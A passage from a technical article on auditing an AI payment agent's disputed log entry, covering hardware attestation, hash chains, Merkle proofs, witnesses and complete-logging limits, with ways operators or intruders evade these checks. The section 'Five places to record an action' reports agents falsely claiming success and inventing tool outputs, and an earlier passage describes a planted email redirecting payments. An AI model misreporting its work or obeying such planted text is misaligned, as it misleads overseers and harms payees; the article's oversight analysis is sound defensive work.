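| 730 | 412 | 37 × 250 + 412 = 9,662 | 662 |
| 731 | 905 | 37 × 662 + 905 = 25,399 | 399 |
| 732 | 118 | 37 × 399 + 118 = 14,881 | 881 |

The hardware then signs a quote containing 881. If the operator later edits the account number in entry 731, the entry's hash changes, say to 640. An auditor who starts from 250 and repeats the calculation now gets 662, 134 and finally 076, which doesn't match the 881 in the quote. Deleting entry 731 would give 612, and swapping it with entry 732 would give 549.

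A forger could easily find an edit that still produces 881 under the toy rule, but finding one is infeasible with a sound hash function.

### What each binding costs and proves

| Binding | Work for each action | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Key's hash in a quote | One ordinary signature, with one quote at startup | Software with access to the attested key signed the entry at some time after creating the key |
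| Entry's hash and a nonce in a quote | One quote | Software on the attested system requested a quote over this entry after somebody issued the nonce |
| Entry's hash in a register | One register update, with a quote from time to time | The register received these entries, in this order, before the quote |

Published timings from different machines give a rough idea of the difference. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) reports that signing a piece of evidence took 0.5 milliseconds inside an SGX enclave and 0.3 milliseconds outside. Jin and colleagues took about 98 milliseconds to generate each answer's attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a TDX virtual machine together with its GPU took 1.16 seconds, with the verifier on the same host to avoid network delays.

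For the payment agent's 1,000 daily entries, those figures add up to half a second, 98 seconds and about 19 minutes. Any of these delays would probably be acceptable for a payment agent, but an agent that makes several tool calls a second could not wait for a full attestation each time. An operator could also combine the methods by signing every entry, adding it to a register, and taking a quote every few minutes or before a large transfer.

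A binding can also fail because it runs in only one direction. Sokolov warns in the August draft that an entry that only refers to a quote does not expose a forged outcome. A forger can write a reference to the noon attestation into any entry. The forgery can be detected only if the entry's hash contributes to the data that the hardware signs. Similarly, a signature ties an entry to the machine only if the quote covers the signing key.

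### Sokolov's four cases

In a small experiment, Sokolov tested the binding that puts the log entry in the quote. An emulated TPM ran on one workstation, and a simulated startup filled four of its registers, one of them with a value representing the AI model. Sokolov wrote an action record, hashed its outcome, combined the hash with a fresh nonce, and put the result into the signed data of a quote. A short program then checked the quote in four situations.

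| Case | What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Nothing | The signature, registers and nonce all pass |
| Swapped model | The value in the model's register | The signature is valid, but the registers don't match the reference |
| Replayed quote | The nonce the checker expects | The freshness check fails |
| Forged outcome | The outcome shown with the good quote | The checker rejects it |

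The swapped model is the most interesting case for an auditor because the record is well formed and the action was authorized, so the change shows only in the registers. Sokolov labels the first three results "attested", "contested" and "expired", which form the platform half of a two-part verdict.

The replayed quote and the forged outcome both fail because the quote's signed data does not equal the value that the checker computes from the outcome and the nonce. The experiment's four cases therefore test fewer than four separate mechanisms.

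Its scope is also narrow, as Sokolov acknowledges. The emulated TPM does not physically protect its key. The model's register held a made-up value, and nobody loaded or hashed an actual model. The action record was invented, and the checker did not examine hardware certificates. The results are good evidence that the binding reacts correctly to the changes Sokolov made, but they provide little evidence about whether an operator could get around it on a real server, where somebody has to arrange for measured software to hash the model as it loads.

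### When the verifier already has the outcome

Sokolov's later experiment, with Project Veraison, put the outcome's hash in a register instead. When the attestation quote covered a different outcome, Veraison returned "contraindicated".

Veraison could detect the false log entry because Sokolov had already given it a reference value calculated from the correct outcome. The verifier of a working payment agent can't have such a value in advance, because every new entry changes the register. In the worked example, someone would have needed to know the hashes 412, 905 and 118 before the agent acted in order to enter 881 as the reference value. A verifier that already held authentic copies of the entries would hardly need the comparison.

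The August draft describes this set-up as a constraint of the experiment and recommends another procedure. The verifier approves the value that the register held before the entries were added, which is 250 in the example. The recorder supplies the entries along with the quote. The verifier then repeats each register update, combines the result with the other registers in the quote, and compares it with the signed value. It also checks the quote's data field against the nonce and the record's hash.

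The recommended procedure works for entries that nobody could predict, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the experiment, in which a match meant that the outcome was the expected one. A false entry still passes if it is the one that went into the register.

### What a TRACE record binds

TRACE, the specification that the Linux Foundation now hosts, puts a binding of this general kind into a standard format. The sample record published with *TRACE* happens to describe a payments agent. It contains:

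- the model's name and version, and a hash of its weights
- the type of TEE and the measurement of the software in it
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system enforced it
- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the tool transcript, and the number of calls
- details of how the software was built
- the verifier's verdict, and a link to a public registry
- a public key

The format combines all of this into a single signed record, so moving the transcript's hash into a record about another machine would invalidate the signature. But the sample covers three tool calls with one hash, so an auditor checking whether they included a particular transfer has to get the full transcript from whoever kept it. The record has no separate field for the system prompt, the agent's memory, or what the bank did.

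Some of the fields also can't be verified from the record alone. The sample includes a weights hash for one of Anthropic's Claude models. An operator that calls such a model over the internet cannot compute that hash, so the value is only a declaration unless the model's supplier vouches for it. The sample also contains a measurement and a verdict, but not the original quote, which the auditor would need to confirm that the record's public key came from the measured environment.

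### Attacks between the check and the entry

Even a good binding connects entry 731 to a system that the verifier examined at other times. This is easy to overlook with launch measurements. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, explains that the hardware collects launch hashes while initializing the machine and that these hashes cannot change afterwards. If the payment agent's virtual machine started at 23:50 the night before, all three quotes contain the measurement from that time, however recently they were signed.

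Security engineers call the resulting weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A launch measurement can't detect an intruder who later alters the agent in memory. If the system also measures programs while it runs, the intruder has to restore the approved software before each check to avoid detection. *ESAU* (2026), a scheme for attesting groups of connected devices, describes a device that behaves maliciously most of the time but presents a legitimate configuration whenever someone checks it. A fixed schedule, such as noon and midnight, makes this easier, so unpredictable checks are preferable.

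Restarting the machine is one way of cleaning up, and an auditor can check for it by comparing the noon and midnight quotes. If the software creates the log's key at startup and never saves it, a restart destroys the key, and the next quote will contain a different one. A TPM's quote also includes a count of restarts.

Checking more often would place each log entry closer to a check. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, checks every two seconds by default, while the scheme in *ESAU* waits 30 minutes to an hour between checks. *ESAU* also notes that existing studies offer no practical standard for choosing the interval. With a two-second interval, entry 731 would fall within two seconds of a check on either side. But at the speed reported in *EnclaveX*, one attestation of a machine with a GPU would take more than half of that interval. Quoting a launch measurement more often also adds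 little, because the value cannot change.

A bank could instead demand an attestation just before a high-impact operation. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, propose that the other party should be able to obtain fresh evidence at that point, tied to the connection already in use. The evidence would cover the platform and the agent's current model, tools and policy. Their Internet-Draft states requirements but doesn't define a protocol. If the bank had used a protocol that met these requirements, the auditor would have a quote from about 17:40, and the unexamined period would shrink from hours to perhaps a few seconds.

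Some decisions need a more recent verdict than others. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), which concerns vehicles communicating with roadside equipment, derives the acceptable response time from the physical situation. For payments, the acceptable age of a verdict might sensibly depend on the amount, with a large transfer requiring a fresh check and a small one relying on an older verdict.

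### Measuring a system while it runs

Frequent checks are more useful when the measurement can change, as it does with IMA, the Linux feature that hashes files as the system opens them. Keylime can check IMA's results from another machine. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes how Keylime's verifier sends a nonce and a list of registers to a small program on the attested machine, which returns a quote. With IMA, the program also returns the list of file hashes. The verifier repeats the register updates to confirm that the list is complete, then compares the files with a policy.

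*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes an early test in which Keylime could detect a forbidden file in under one second, then isolate the server by revoking its network and disk keys. The researchers also tested how much IMA slows a machine down by compiling the Linux kernel, a task that opens many files, and found no noticeable slowdown.

Because IMA's list is append-only and its register keeps every hash until the next restart, the midnight quote also covers files that Linux opened that afternoon. If an intruder ran a forbidden program at 14:00 and deleted it at 15:00, its hash would still be in the list.

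However, the method is limited to files. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists what the system can attest: startup logs, IMA's file logs and the TPM's registers. An attack that alters a running program in memory without opening a new file may leave no trace in any of these.

IMA doesn't cover every file either. In a message to Linux developers, Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, warned that IMA may not show the full history of which programs ran, citing policies that exclude directories or entire file systems.

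Other researchers measure memory directly. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for the TEE in many Arm processors, rehashes parts of the kernel and applications at set intervals. If a hash has changed, PDRIMA can block the application or raise an alarm. It hashes only static parts, such as program code, because data changes in normal use and has no correct hash to compare with. PDRIMA would therefore catch an intruder who rewrote the payment agent's code, but not one who changed an account number in its working data.

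The measuring code also has to survive an attack on the program it measures. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) puts that code in a protected part of the application's own memory. The design depends on seven conditions, including that the application cannot give itself access to the protected part, jump into the middle of its code, or alter it through the kernel. If the conditions hold, the protected code remains trustworthy even after an attacker controls the rest of the application. This is stronger than what a launch measurement provides, but it relies on the kernel to enforce several of the conditions.

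Some schemes attest a program's execution, meaning the path it took through its instructions. This suits a controller with a fixed set of correct paths. It would probably be less informative for a language model, because the model performs much the same calculations, with different numbers, whichever supplier it decides to pay.

### Changes in memory and context

An agent's behavior can therefore change even when none of its code does. Suppose the payment agent reads an email at 14:10 claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The agent saves a note with the new account number. At 17:40 it reads the note, puts it into the model's context (the text the model works from) and sends the money to that account. The noon and midnight quotes have identical measurements, IMA's list contains no new program, and a check of the code at 17:40 would also have passed.

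More frequent attestation cannot solve this, because a context that should change with every task has no approved value. Jiang and Wang say that "committed runtime context" may change during an open connection, but they do not specify how an agent should commit to it. The measured recorder could hash the full context before each payment and put the hash in the log entry. The auditor could then ask the operator for the text behind entry 731 and use the hash to check that it is the original. This would keep the operator from passing off a more convenient version later, but it wouldn't show whether what the email said was true.

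### What the noon and midnight checks show about entry 731

Entry 731 is timestamped 17:40, which is 5 hours and 40 minutes after one attestation and 6 hours and 20 minutes before the next. How much the quotes from those two attestations show about the entry depends on what the operator set up beforehand. The table assumes the hardware and its keys are sound.

| What the auditor finds | What follows for entry 731 |
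|---|---|
| Two valid quotes and no binding | Nothing about which machine wrote the entry |
| The same startup key in both quotes, and its signature on the entry | Software with access to the attested key signed the entry, and the machine did not restart between the checks |
| A log register that matches entries 1 to 490 at noon and 1 to 1,000 at midnight | The entry went into the register after the noon quote and before the midnight one |
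| An IMA list at midnight with only approved files | Linux opened no unapproved file that the policy covers, from startup to midnight |

The register sets limits on when entry 731 could have been added, without relying on the operator's clock. If both quotes answered fresh nonces from an independent verifier, the operator could not have inserted the entry the next morning. But those limits are twelve hours apart, so the operator could have written the entry at 23:00 and dated it 17:40, as long as it went into the register before entry 732.

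Even together, the four findings don't rule out that an intruder took control of the running agent at 14:00, changed it only in memory, and had it sign a false entry. The key, the register and the list of files would look the same as they would without the intrusion. Good results at both ends make some explanations less likely, such as an operator replacing the program files at lunchtime and putting them back in the evening, but they don't establish that the approved software was still in control at 17:40.

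## Checking that the log is unaltered and unbroken

A binding can show which system wrote entry 731, but someone may have changed or removed entries afterwards. Hash chains and Merkle trees make these changes detectable, as long as someone outside the operator's control has kept a hash to compare the log with.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each new value combines the previous value with the new entry:

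$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, X_i)$$

A TPM register performs this calculation, but ordinary software can do it too and store each value in the log beside its entry. As in the register example, changing any entry changes every later value.

Checking a single entry against a hash chain takes a lot of data. To connect entry 731 with the final value, $C_{1000}$, the auditor needs all 269 later entries or their hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that checking a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million takes about 800 MB with a hash chain and about 3 KB with the paper's tree-based design.

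### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, remains. We can combine each pair with the toy rule from the register example, which multiplies the left value by 37, adds the right value, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose eight entries have the hashes 214, 530, 871, 396, 745, 228, 603 and 957.

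| Entries covered | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 37 × 214 + 530 = 8,448 | 448 |
| 3–4 | 37 × 871 + 396 = 32,623 | 623 |
| 5–6 | 37 × 745 + 228 = 27,793 | 793 |
| 7–8 | 37 × 603 + 957 = 23,268 | 268 |
| 1–4 | 37 × 448 + 623 = 17,199 | 199 |
| 5–8 | 37 × 793 + 268 = 29,609 | 609 |
| 1–8 (the root) | 37 × 199 + 609 = 7,972 | 972 |

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If the auditor already has the root, 972, the operator can prove that entry 5 is included by sending the entry and three hashes: 228 for entry 6, 268 for entries 7–8, and 199 for entries 1–4. The auditor hashes entry 5 and gets 745. Combining 745 with 228 gives 793, combining that with 268 gives 609, and putting 199 on the left gives 972. If the operator had changed entry 5 so that its hash was 311, the same steps would give 735, 463 and then 826 instead of 972.

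A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the operator published a root when the log had only six entries. To get that root, the operator combined 199 with 793, which gives 8,156, and dropped the first digit to leave 156. The operator now sends 199, 793 and 268. The auditor combines the first two and gets the old root, 156. The auditor then combines 793 with 268 to get 609, and 199 with 609 to get the new root, 972. Both roots are computed from 199 and 793, so the first six entries are the same in both logs. With a sound hash function, an operator who had changed entry 5 after publishing the old root could not find hashes that pass both checks.

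Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A tree with ten levels has room for 1,024 entries, so the proof for entry 731 in a log of 1,000 has 10 hashes, or 320 bytes with a 32-byte hash function. An auditor could read all 1,000 entries, so the short proof is more useful if the operator keeps several customers' payments in one log and cannot show them all to the auditor.

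Crosby and Wallach also let each point in the tree carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment. If an auditor asks for every payment above $10,000, the operator can leave out any branch whose maximum is $10,000 or less. The hashes cover the maximums too, so the auditor can check that the list includes every logged payment above $10,000. However, Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an entry labels it correctly.

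### What a valid chain leaves possible

An operator who deletes entries can recompute the hashes, so a valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source recorder for AI agents, describes a remedy in which an outside party, called a witness, periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. A witness run by the operator gives the customer no assurance.

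The simplest way to alter the log is to cut off its end. If the operator deletes entries 731 to 1,000, the first 730 still form a valid chain. Sequence numbers, which require little more than writing entries one at a time, reveal entries missing from the middle but not from the end. A witness that recorded a count of 1,000 at midnight would reveal the deletion. The agent could also end each day's log with a signed closing entry, whose absence would be noticeable.

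An operator can also rebuild the whole log without entry 731, renumber the later entries and, if they can use the signing key, sign everything again. Publishing roots exposes this, but only for entries that a published root already covers. A root takes only a few dozen bytes, so the main difficulty is arranging for somebody independent to receive and keep it. Publishing roots frequently with entry counts also reveals how busy the agent is.

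In a split view, the operator shows different logs to different people. The bank might receive a log that contains entry 731 and the company one that doesn't, each with a valid chain and its own root. Comparing the roots is the only way to detect this. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a root pass it on to auditors, or that the logger publish it where everyone sees the same value. *Agent Record*, an IETF draft from August 2026, uses witnesses, who check that each new root is consistent with earlier ones and add their own signatures. Someone has to run and pay for these witnesses, and a witness that colludes with the operator offers no protection.

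Running the recorder in a TEE gives the operator another way to replace log entries. Protected memory is lost when the machine shuts down, so software that continues a log after a restart has to save its state, usually encrypted on the operator's disk. Encryption prevents the operator from reading or editing the saved state, but not from restoring an older copy. Suppose the recorder saved its state at 15:00, after entry 618. After entry 731, the operator could restore the 15:00 copy and have the agent write different entries from 619 onwards. If the saved state included the signing key, the new entries would have genuine signatures and no gap in their numbers.

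A hardware counter that can only go up is the usual defense against this rollback. Each time the software saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with that state. After a restart, it rejects any state whose value is lower than the counter's. Such counters tend to be slow and to wear out after a limited number of writes. The software can raise the counter once per batch of entries, but an operator could then roll back the latest batch. A crash after the counter is raised but before the state is saved can also leave the software without a state it will accept. On a virtual TPM, the counter helps only if the operator cannot restore an old copy of the TPM's own state.

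A witness can detect a rollback even without a counter if it received a root after entry 619 and before the operator restored the old state, because the rewritten log would not extend that root.

### From evolving keys to transparency services

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that works properly until an attacker takes it over. The machine and a trusted computer share a secret starting key, $A_0$. After each entry, the machine hashes the key to produce the next one and erases the old key. In simplified form:

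$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

The machine uses the current key to authenticate the latest value in a hash chain. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 731 finds only the next key and cannot derive the earlier keys from it. If the attacker rewrites entry 731, the trusted computer will detect the change when it next checks the log.

The attacker can still write whatever they like from then on and delete old entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it, and that prevention takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. Lost records can seriously hamper an investigation. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recorder in Zorz's article, mentions a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. He says the company could retrieve only some of the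 agent's logs.

The 1998 design protects better against an outside intruder than against a dishonest operator, who could have copied $A_0$ at the start. Protecting against the operator would require measured software inside a TEE to create the key and erase each old version. The auditor also has to rely on the trusted computer, which holds $A_0$ and could forge any entry. Schneier and Kelsey made forgery harder by having machines record each other's latest chain values, an early form of witnessing.

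Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the logging machine starts out honest. In their model, auditors regularly make the machine prove that old entries are still present and that each new root extends earlier ones. They stress that an operator who knows nobody will check a root can tamper with the entries it covers. Some auditor therefore has to check the roots, or at least a random sample that the operator can't predict.

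Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees on a large scale. The IETF later generalized the idea in SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies a published registration policy. The service then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The published example receipt is for a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, like the proof for entry 5 above.

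The architecture requires every service to maintain a single history that it cannot edit or reorder, and to let authorized auditors replay it. Services must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. An auditor who has only a registration receipt for entry 731 knows that the service committed to a log containing it, but not that everyone else saw the same log. To check that, the auditor needs access to the service's log, or to roots that other people received. Birkholz and colleagues also note that transparency doesn't stop an issuer from making a false statement, although it makes the statement harder to disown later.

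### Two record formats for agents

The SCITT architecture is an IETF standards-track document written for software supply chains. Several drafts adapt it to AI agents, including Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), which uses registration to address split views and missing ends. Two of the other drafts protect the record in quite different ways.

In the August 31 version of their draft on conversation records, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele put a whole conversation into one record with one signature. Entries can refer to a parent entry, but the format has no hash chain or sequence numbers. Changing or removing an entry after the recorder signs makes the signature invalid, but the record does not show changes made before then. Birkholz et al. tell recorders to sign only when the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, so a recorder that treats a whole day as one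 conversation could leave entry 731 unprotected for more than six hours.

The record also has a header that the signature doesn't cover. It holds a summary for quick inspection, including the session's start and end times. An auditor should therefore take these times from the signed content where it includes them.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, requires a separate signed record for each "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data. The operator signs the record and sends it to an independent custodian, who runs the transparency service. Each record's chain value is

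$$C_i = H(h_i \,\|\, C_{i-1} \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, a)$$

where $h_i$ is the hash of the record's content, $t_i$ is the time of the action and $a$ is the agent's identifier. To verify a record, the auditor recomputes the content hash and the chain value, checks the signature, and confirms that the sequence number is exactly one higher than the previous record's. A gap counts as a failure, just like a bad signature, and the custodian must refuse a record that would create one.

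| | Conversation records | Emirdag's action records |
|---|---|---|
| What one signature covers | A conversation, or the part up to a checkpoint | One material action |
| Links between entries | Optional references | A hash chain and sequence numbers |
| Content | Can include full prompts, tool arguments and results | Hashes of inputs and outputs, with optional summaries |
| Outside party | Optional transparency service | Required independent custodian |

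The sequence rule is useful in a dispute about missing records, but a gap is evidence of suppression only for actions that had already received a number. Emirdag therefore overstates the rule's value in arguing that gaps would provide such evidence even if an attacker had taken over the recording software. Each agent identifier also has its own chain, so a payment made under a second identifier would leave no gap in the first.

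The conversation format is probably more useful for finding out why the agent paid, because it can include the text of a fraudulent email that misled the agent. In Emirdag's format, reading the email might not count as a material action with its own record. An operator could reasonably use both formats, putting a hash of the signed conversation into each payment's record if the conversation has a checkpoint just before the payment.

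Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian can collude to invent or suppress records. A company that acts as both therefore gets none of the intended protection. The draft is one person's proposal, and its first version was due to expire on October 15, 2026.

### How long an entry stays unprotected

The longer the time between an event and its first outside commitment, the more an intruder or operator can rewrite. Schneier and Kelsey let the system's designer choose this interval. If the designer expects attackers to take over a machine once a minute, the machine should send its entries to the trusted computer at least once or twice a minute. A machine that attackers seldom reach can wait longer. Emirdag sets a fixed limit of 300 seconds between capturing an action and submitting its record. Neither figure is based on measurements of how quickly intruders alter logs.

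The payment agent writes about 42 entries an hour. A root every five minutes would leave three or four entries exposed at a time, an hourly root up to 42, and a daily root up to 1,000.

Computing speed is unlikely to prevent a short interval. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, and moving the signatures to other hardware raised this to 10,500. A payment agent needs a tiny fraction of that speed. The delay depends mostly on how often the operator contacts an outside party.

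Evolving keys protect an entry from later intruders as soon as the machine replaces the key, even if the machine has no outside contact. An intruder who arrives before the replacement can still alter the newest entry, and nobody learns of tampering until the trusted computer checks the log.

Emirdag's 300-second limit runs from the capture time reported by the operator's software, and the draft sets no limit on the delay between an action and its capture. An operator could therefore meet the timing rule by submitting a record at 23:00 that gives 17:40 as the time of the payment and 22:58 as the time of capture. The auditor should compare the stated time of the action with the custodian's own admission time.

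### What the auditor should request

For entry 731, the auditor should ask for:

- the roots that any outside party received before and after 17:40, with their entry counts and times of arrival
- an inclusion proof for entry 731 in the first root after 17:40, and consistency proofs linking that root to the earlier and later ones
- any roots or registration receipts that the bank and the company received that day, to compare with the operator's
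- the complete run of sequence numbers, including the final count
- the recorder's restart history and, if it saves its state, the counter values

Suppose an independent witness received a root covering 703 entries at 17:00 and another covering 745 at 18:00. If the proofs are valid, entry 731 was added to the log between those times and has not changed since 18:00. The operator would have had at most 20 minutes after 17:40 to alter it unnoticed, instead of more than six hours.

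If there was no witness, the midnight quote can serve as the outside commitment, provided it covers the log's register and an independent verifier kept it. Without any such root or quote, the operator could have produced the whole log after the company complained.

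## Checking the log against what happened

Entry 731 may be false even if nobody has changed it since the recorder wrote it, and the log may leave out other payments. Both risks depend largely on where the recorder runs and what activity it can capture there.

### Five places to record an action

The agent's own account is the weakest record. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behavior, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota during a Gmail clean-up and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Another model, GLM 5.3 FlashX, invented tool outputs and return numbers for an Amazon return that had failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports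 by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated success, for example by treating a passed test as proof of something the test did not cover. If the payment agent writes "I paid the supplier", the auditor should check that it did.

The program that runs the agent's tools, often called the harness, is better placed because it makes the calls itself. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for every call with a key the model cannot use, so a call the model invents has no receipt. But an operator who controls the harness can sign whatever they like.

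Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. They added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness write false records in 28 runs, and the chain verified in every run. The harness omitted the model's reply in 14 of the runs and invented a sentence in the other 14.

Dai and colleagues also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, rejected replies were missing from the log for this reason or one similar reason. The rejected calls never ran, so this fault would not hide a payment. But the software was unmodified, so its measurement would have matched the reference value.

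A proxy, such as the gateway that Sharif prefers, records requests on their way to outside services. Running the proxy on a separate machine can keep its records out of reach of an intruder who has taken over the agent, but the agent's attestation then doesn't cover the proxy.

The operating system can record what happens after a tool call starts. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a framework's log shows a shell command but can miss some of what the command goes on to do. The system's own log shows which files and connections a process opened, but not whether the process was doing what the user asked. AgentSight records both system events and the agent's decrypted exchanges with its model, then links them by process ancestry, timing and matching text. It slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

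These links can break if the agent arranges for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs an hourly job. The system's scheduler runs the job long after the agent has finished, so neither timing nor ancestry connects the job to the agent. AgentLoupe labels the files an agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs them. In testing, AgentLoupe traced a delayed attack back to the exchange that caused it and slowed three tasks by at most 8%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels are wrong.

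The service that receives the request can also keep a record. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) want such records to show the request as the service observed it, not as the agent reported it. Their draft provides no way to handle a service that refuses to record, or collusion among everyone involved.

| Where the record is made | Who could falsify it | What it can't see | Does attesting the agent's machine cover it? |
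|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | The model, anyone who misleads it, or the operator | Anything outside the model's context | No, although it can help show that the text is the original |
| Harness | Its developer, the operator or an intruder | What a program does after the harness starts it | Yes, if the measurement includes the harness |
| Proxy | Whoever runs it | Requests that take another route | Only if the proxy runs inside the measured system |
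| Operating system | An administrator or an intruder with full rights | The purpose of an action, and what a remote service did | Yes, if the measurement includes the kernel and the recording program |
| Receiving service | The service, alone or with the operator | The agent's other actions, and its reasons | No |

### When a log is complete

A payment log is complete only if every payment route available to the agent goes through the recorder and the recorder keeps every record. Zhao proves that checking the log alone cannot establish this. Two days could have identical logs even if the agent did only what the log lists on one day and also made an unlogged transfer on the other. A check that uses only the log must give the same result for both days, so it can't reliably certify that the log is complete. Outside copies of the root don't help, because the missing transfer doesn't change them.

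*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can act. The paper studies controls that check actions before allowing them, but a recorder in the same position misses the same actions. A basic gateway in front of the agent reliably covers one route, tool calls over HTTP, and it covers three if the deployment also sends local tool calls through it. Controls in the harness cover five. A control in the kernel could cover 13, or possibly 14 depending on the set-up, but would miss tools that work entirely in the harness's memory.

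Five routes bypass every control except one in the kernel. They include network connections that a tool's code opens directly, programs that keep running after a call returns, and jobs handed to a scheduler. A harness log and a gateway log together therefore don't cover these routes.

These figures come mostly from analysis, since the experiments covered only four of the 15 routes. A product can also detect less than its position allows. ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the tests, missed eight of 15 actions, including all seven tool calls. The auditor should therefore check both where the recorder was installed and what it could capture.

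The operator can also block routes instead of monitoring them. In the guardscope experiments, a firewall that denied direct outside connections stopped both attempts to go around the gateway. If the payment agent's firewall rules are part of its measured image, the attestation shows that the machine started with them. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a wrapper that signs a receipt for each tool call, and a verifier that rejects calls without one. Gupta concludes that the agent cannot perform an undetected operation, but this is true only if the agent cannot reach any tool without going through the wrapper.

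Even if the machine is perfectly enclosed, its log can miss payments from the company's bank account, because anyone with the bank credentials can pay from a laptop. The log could cover every payment if the bank accepted only instructions signed with a key that never leaves the measured recorder.

A recorder can also lose entries in a crash. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that approves or refuses each tool call and saves its decision before answering. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, every answer that reached a client had a record. When Shaw let the database confirm each write before it had reached the disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every hash chain still passed verification.

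Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second, which is more than enough for an agent with 42 log entries an hour. The auditor should also check what happens when the service is unavailable. By default, this service lets the tool call run and leaves a marker in a local journal, but the operator can set it to refuse the call.

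### Receipts from the receiving service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives a request signs a receipt for it. With each call, the agent presents an authorization token containing an encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner, which in the disputed payment would be the company. The bank would check the token, carry out or refuse the transfer, and write a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the outcome and the time. It would encrypt the receipt with the company's key so that only the company could read it. The bank would then sign the receipt and publish it in a transparency log, where the company could later look up the receipts for that token.

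Neither the agent nor the operator has the bank's signing key, so even an operator with full control of the agent's machine can't forge a receipt. But the receipt identifies the token rather than the software that presented it. An employee who copied the token and sent the transfer by hand would get an equally valid receipt.

Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. That may be enough to expose an invented story involving several services. To check a single transfer, the auditor needs the bank to be honest, since even an honest email provider can't confirm a payment it has no record of.

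Receipts take little computing time or storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds, and each receipt occupied 467 bytes. The test used a simulated transparency log, so these times don't include network delays.

Figuera acknowledges that receipts have limits. If the agent calls no participating service, there is no receipt, so the owner can't tell an idle agent from one that acted elsewhere. A service can collude with the operator and sign a false receipt, or sign a second receipt for an old event. The company also can't assume it has found every receipt, because a log operator could return ten that pass their checks and withhold ten more. The company could guard against this by scanning the whole log or by having services publish to several logs.

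Adoption is the most immediate obstacle. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026, because services have little reason to issue receipts. Regulation or payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts could change that. A bank already keeps its own transaction records, so an auditor can get much of the benefit without Sello. Sello would add more for services that keep poor records or can easily rewrite them.

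### Notarized web traffic

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require the service to change anything. The method, VET, begins with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. A verifier can then check whether an output came from an agent with that configuration, even if the operator is dishonest.

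VET can use a notary when the agent reaches a model or tool over the web. The notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent's machine and the service, so the operator cannot complete it alone. The notary can't read the traffic, but it signs a commitment to the transcript at the end. The operator can then reveal the relevant part of the transcript, such as the model's answer, and keep passwords hidden.

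In the disputed payment, the measurement doesn't cover the model, but a notarized transcript could show what the model company's server sent back before the agent paid.

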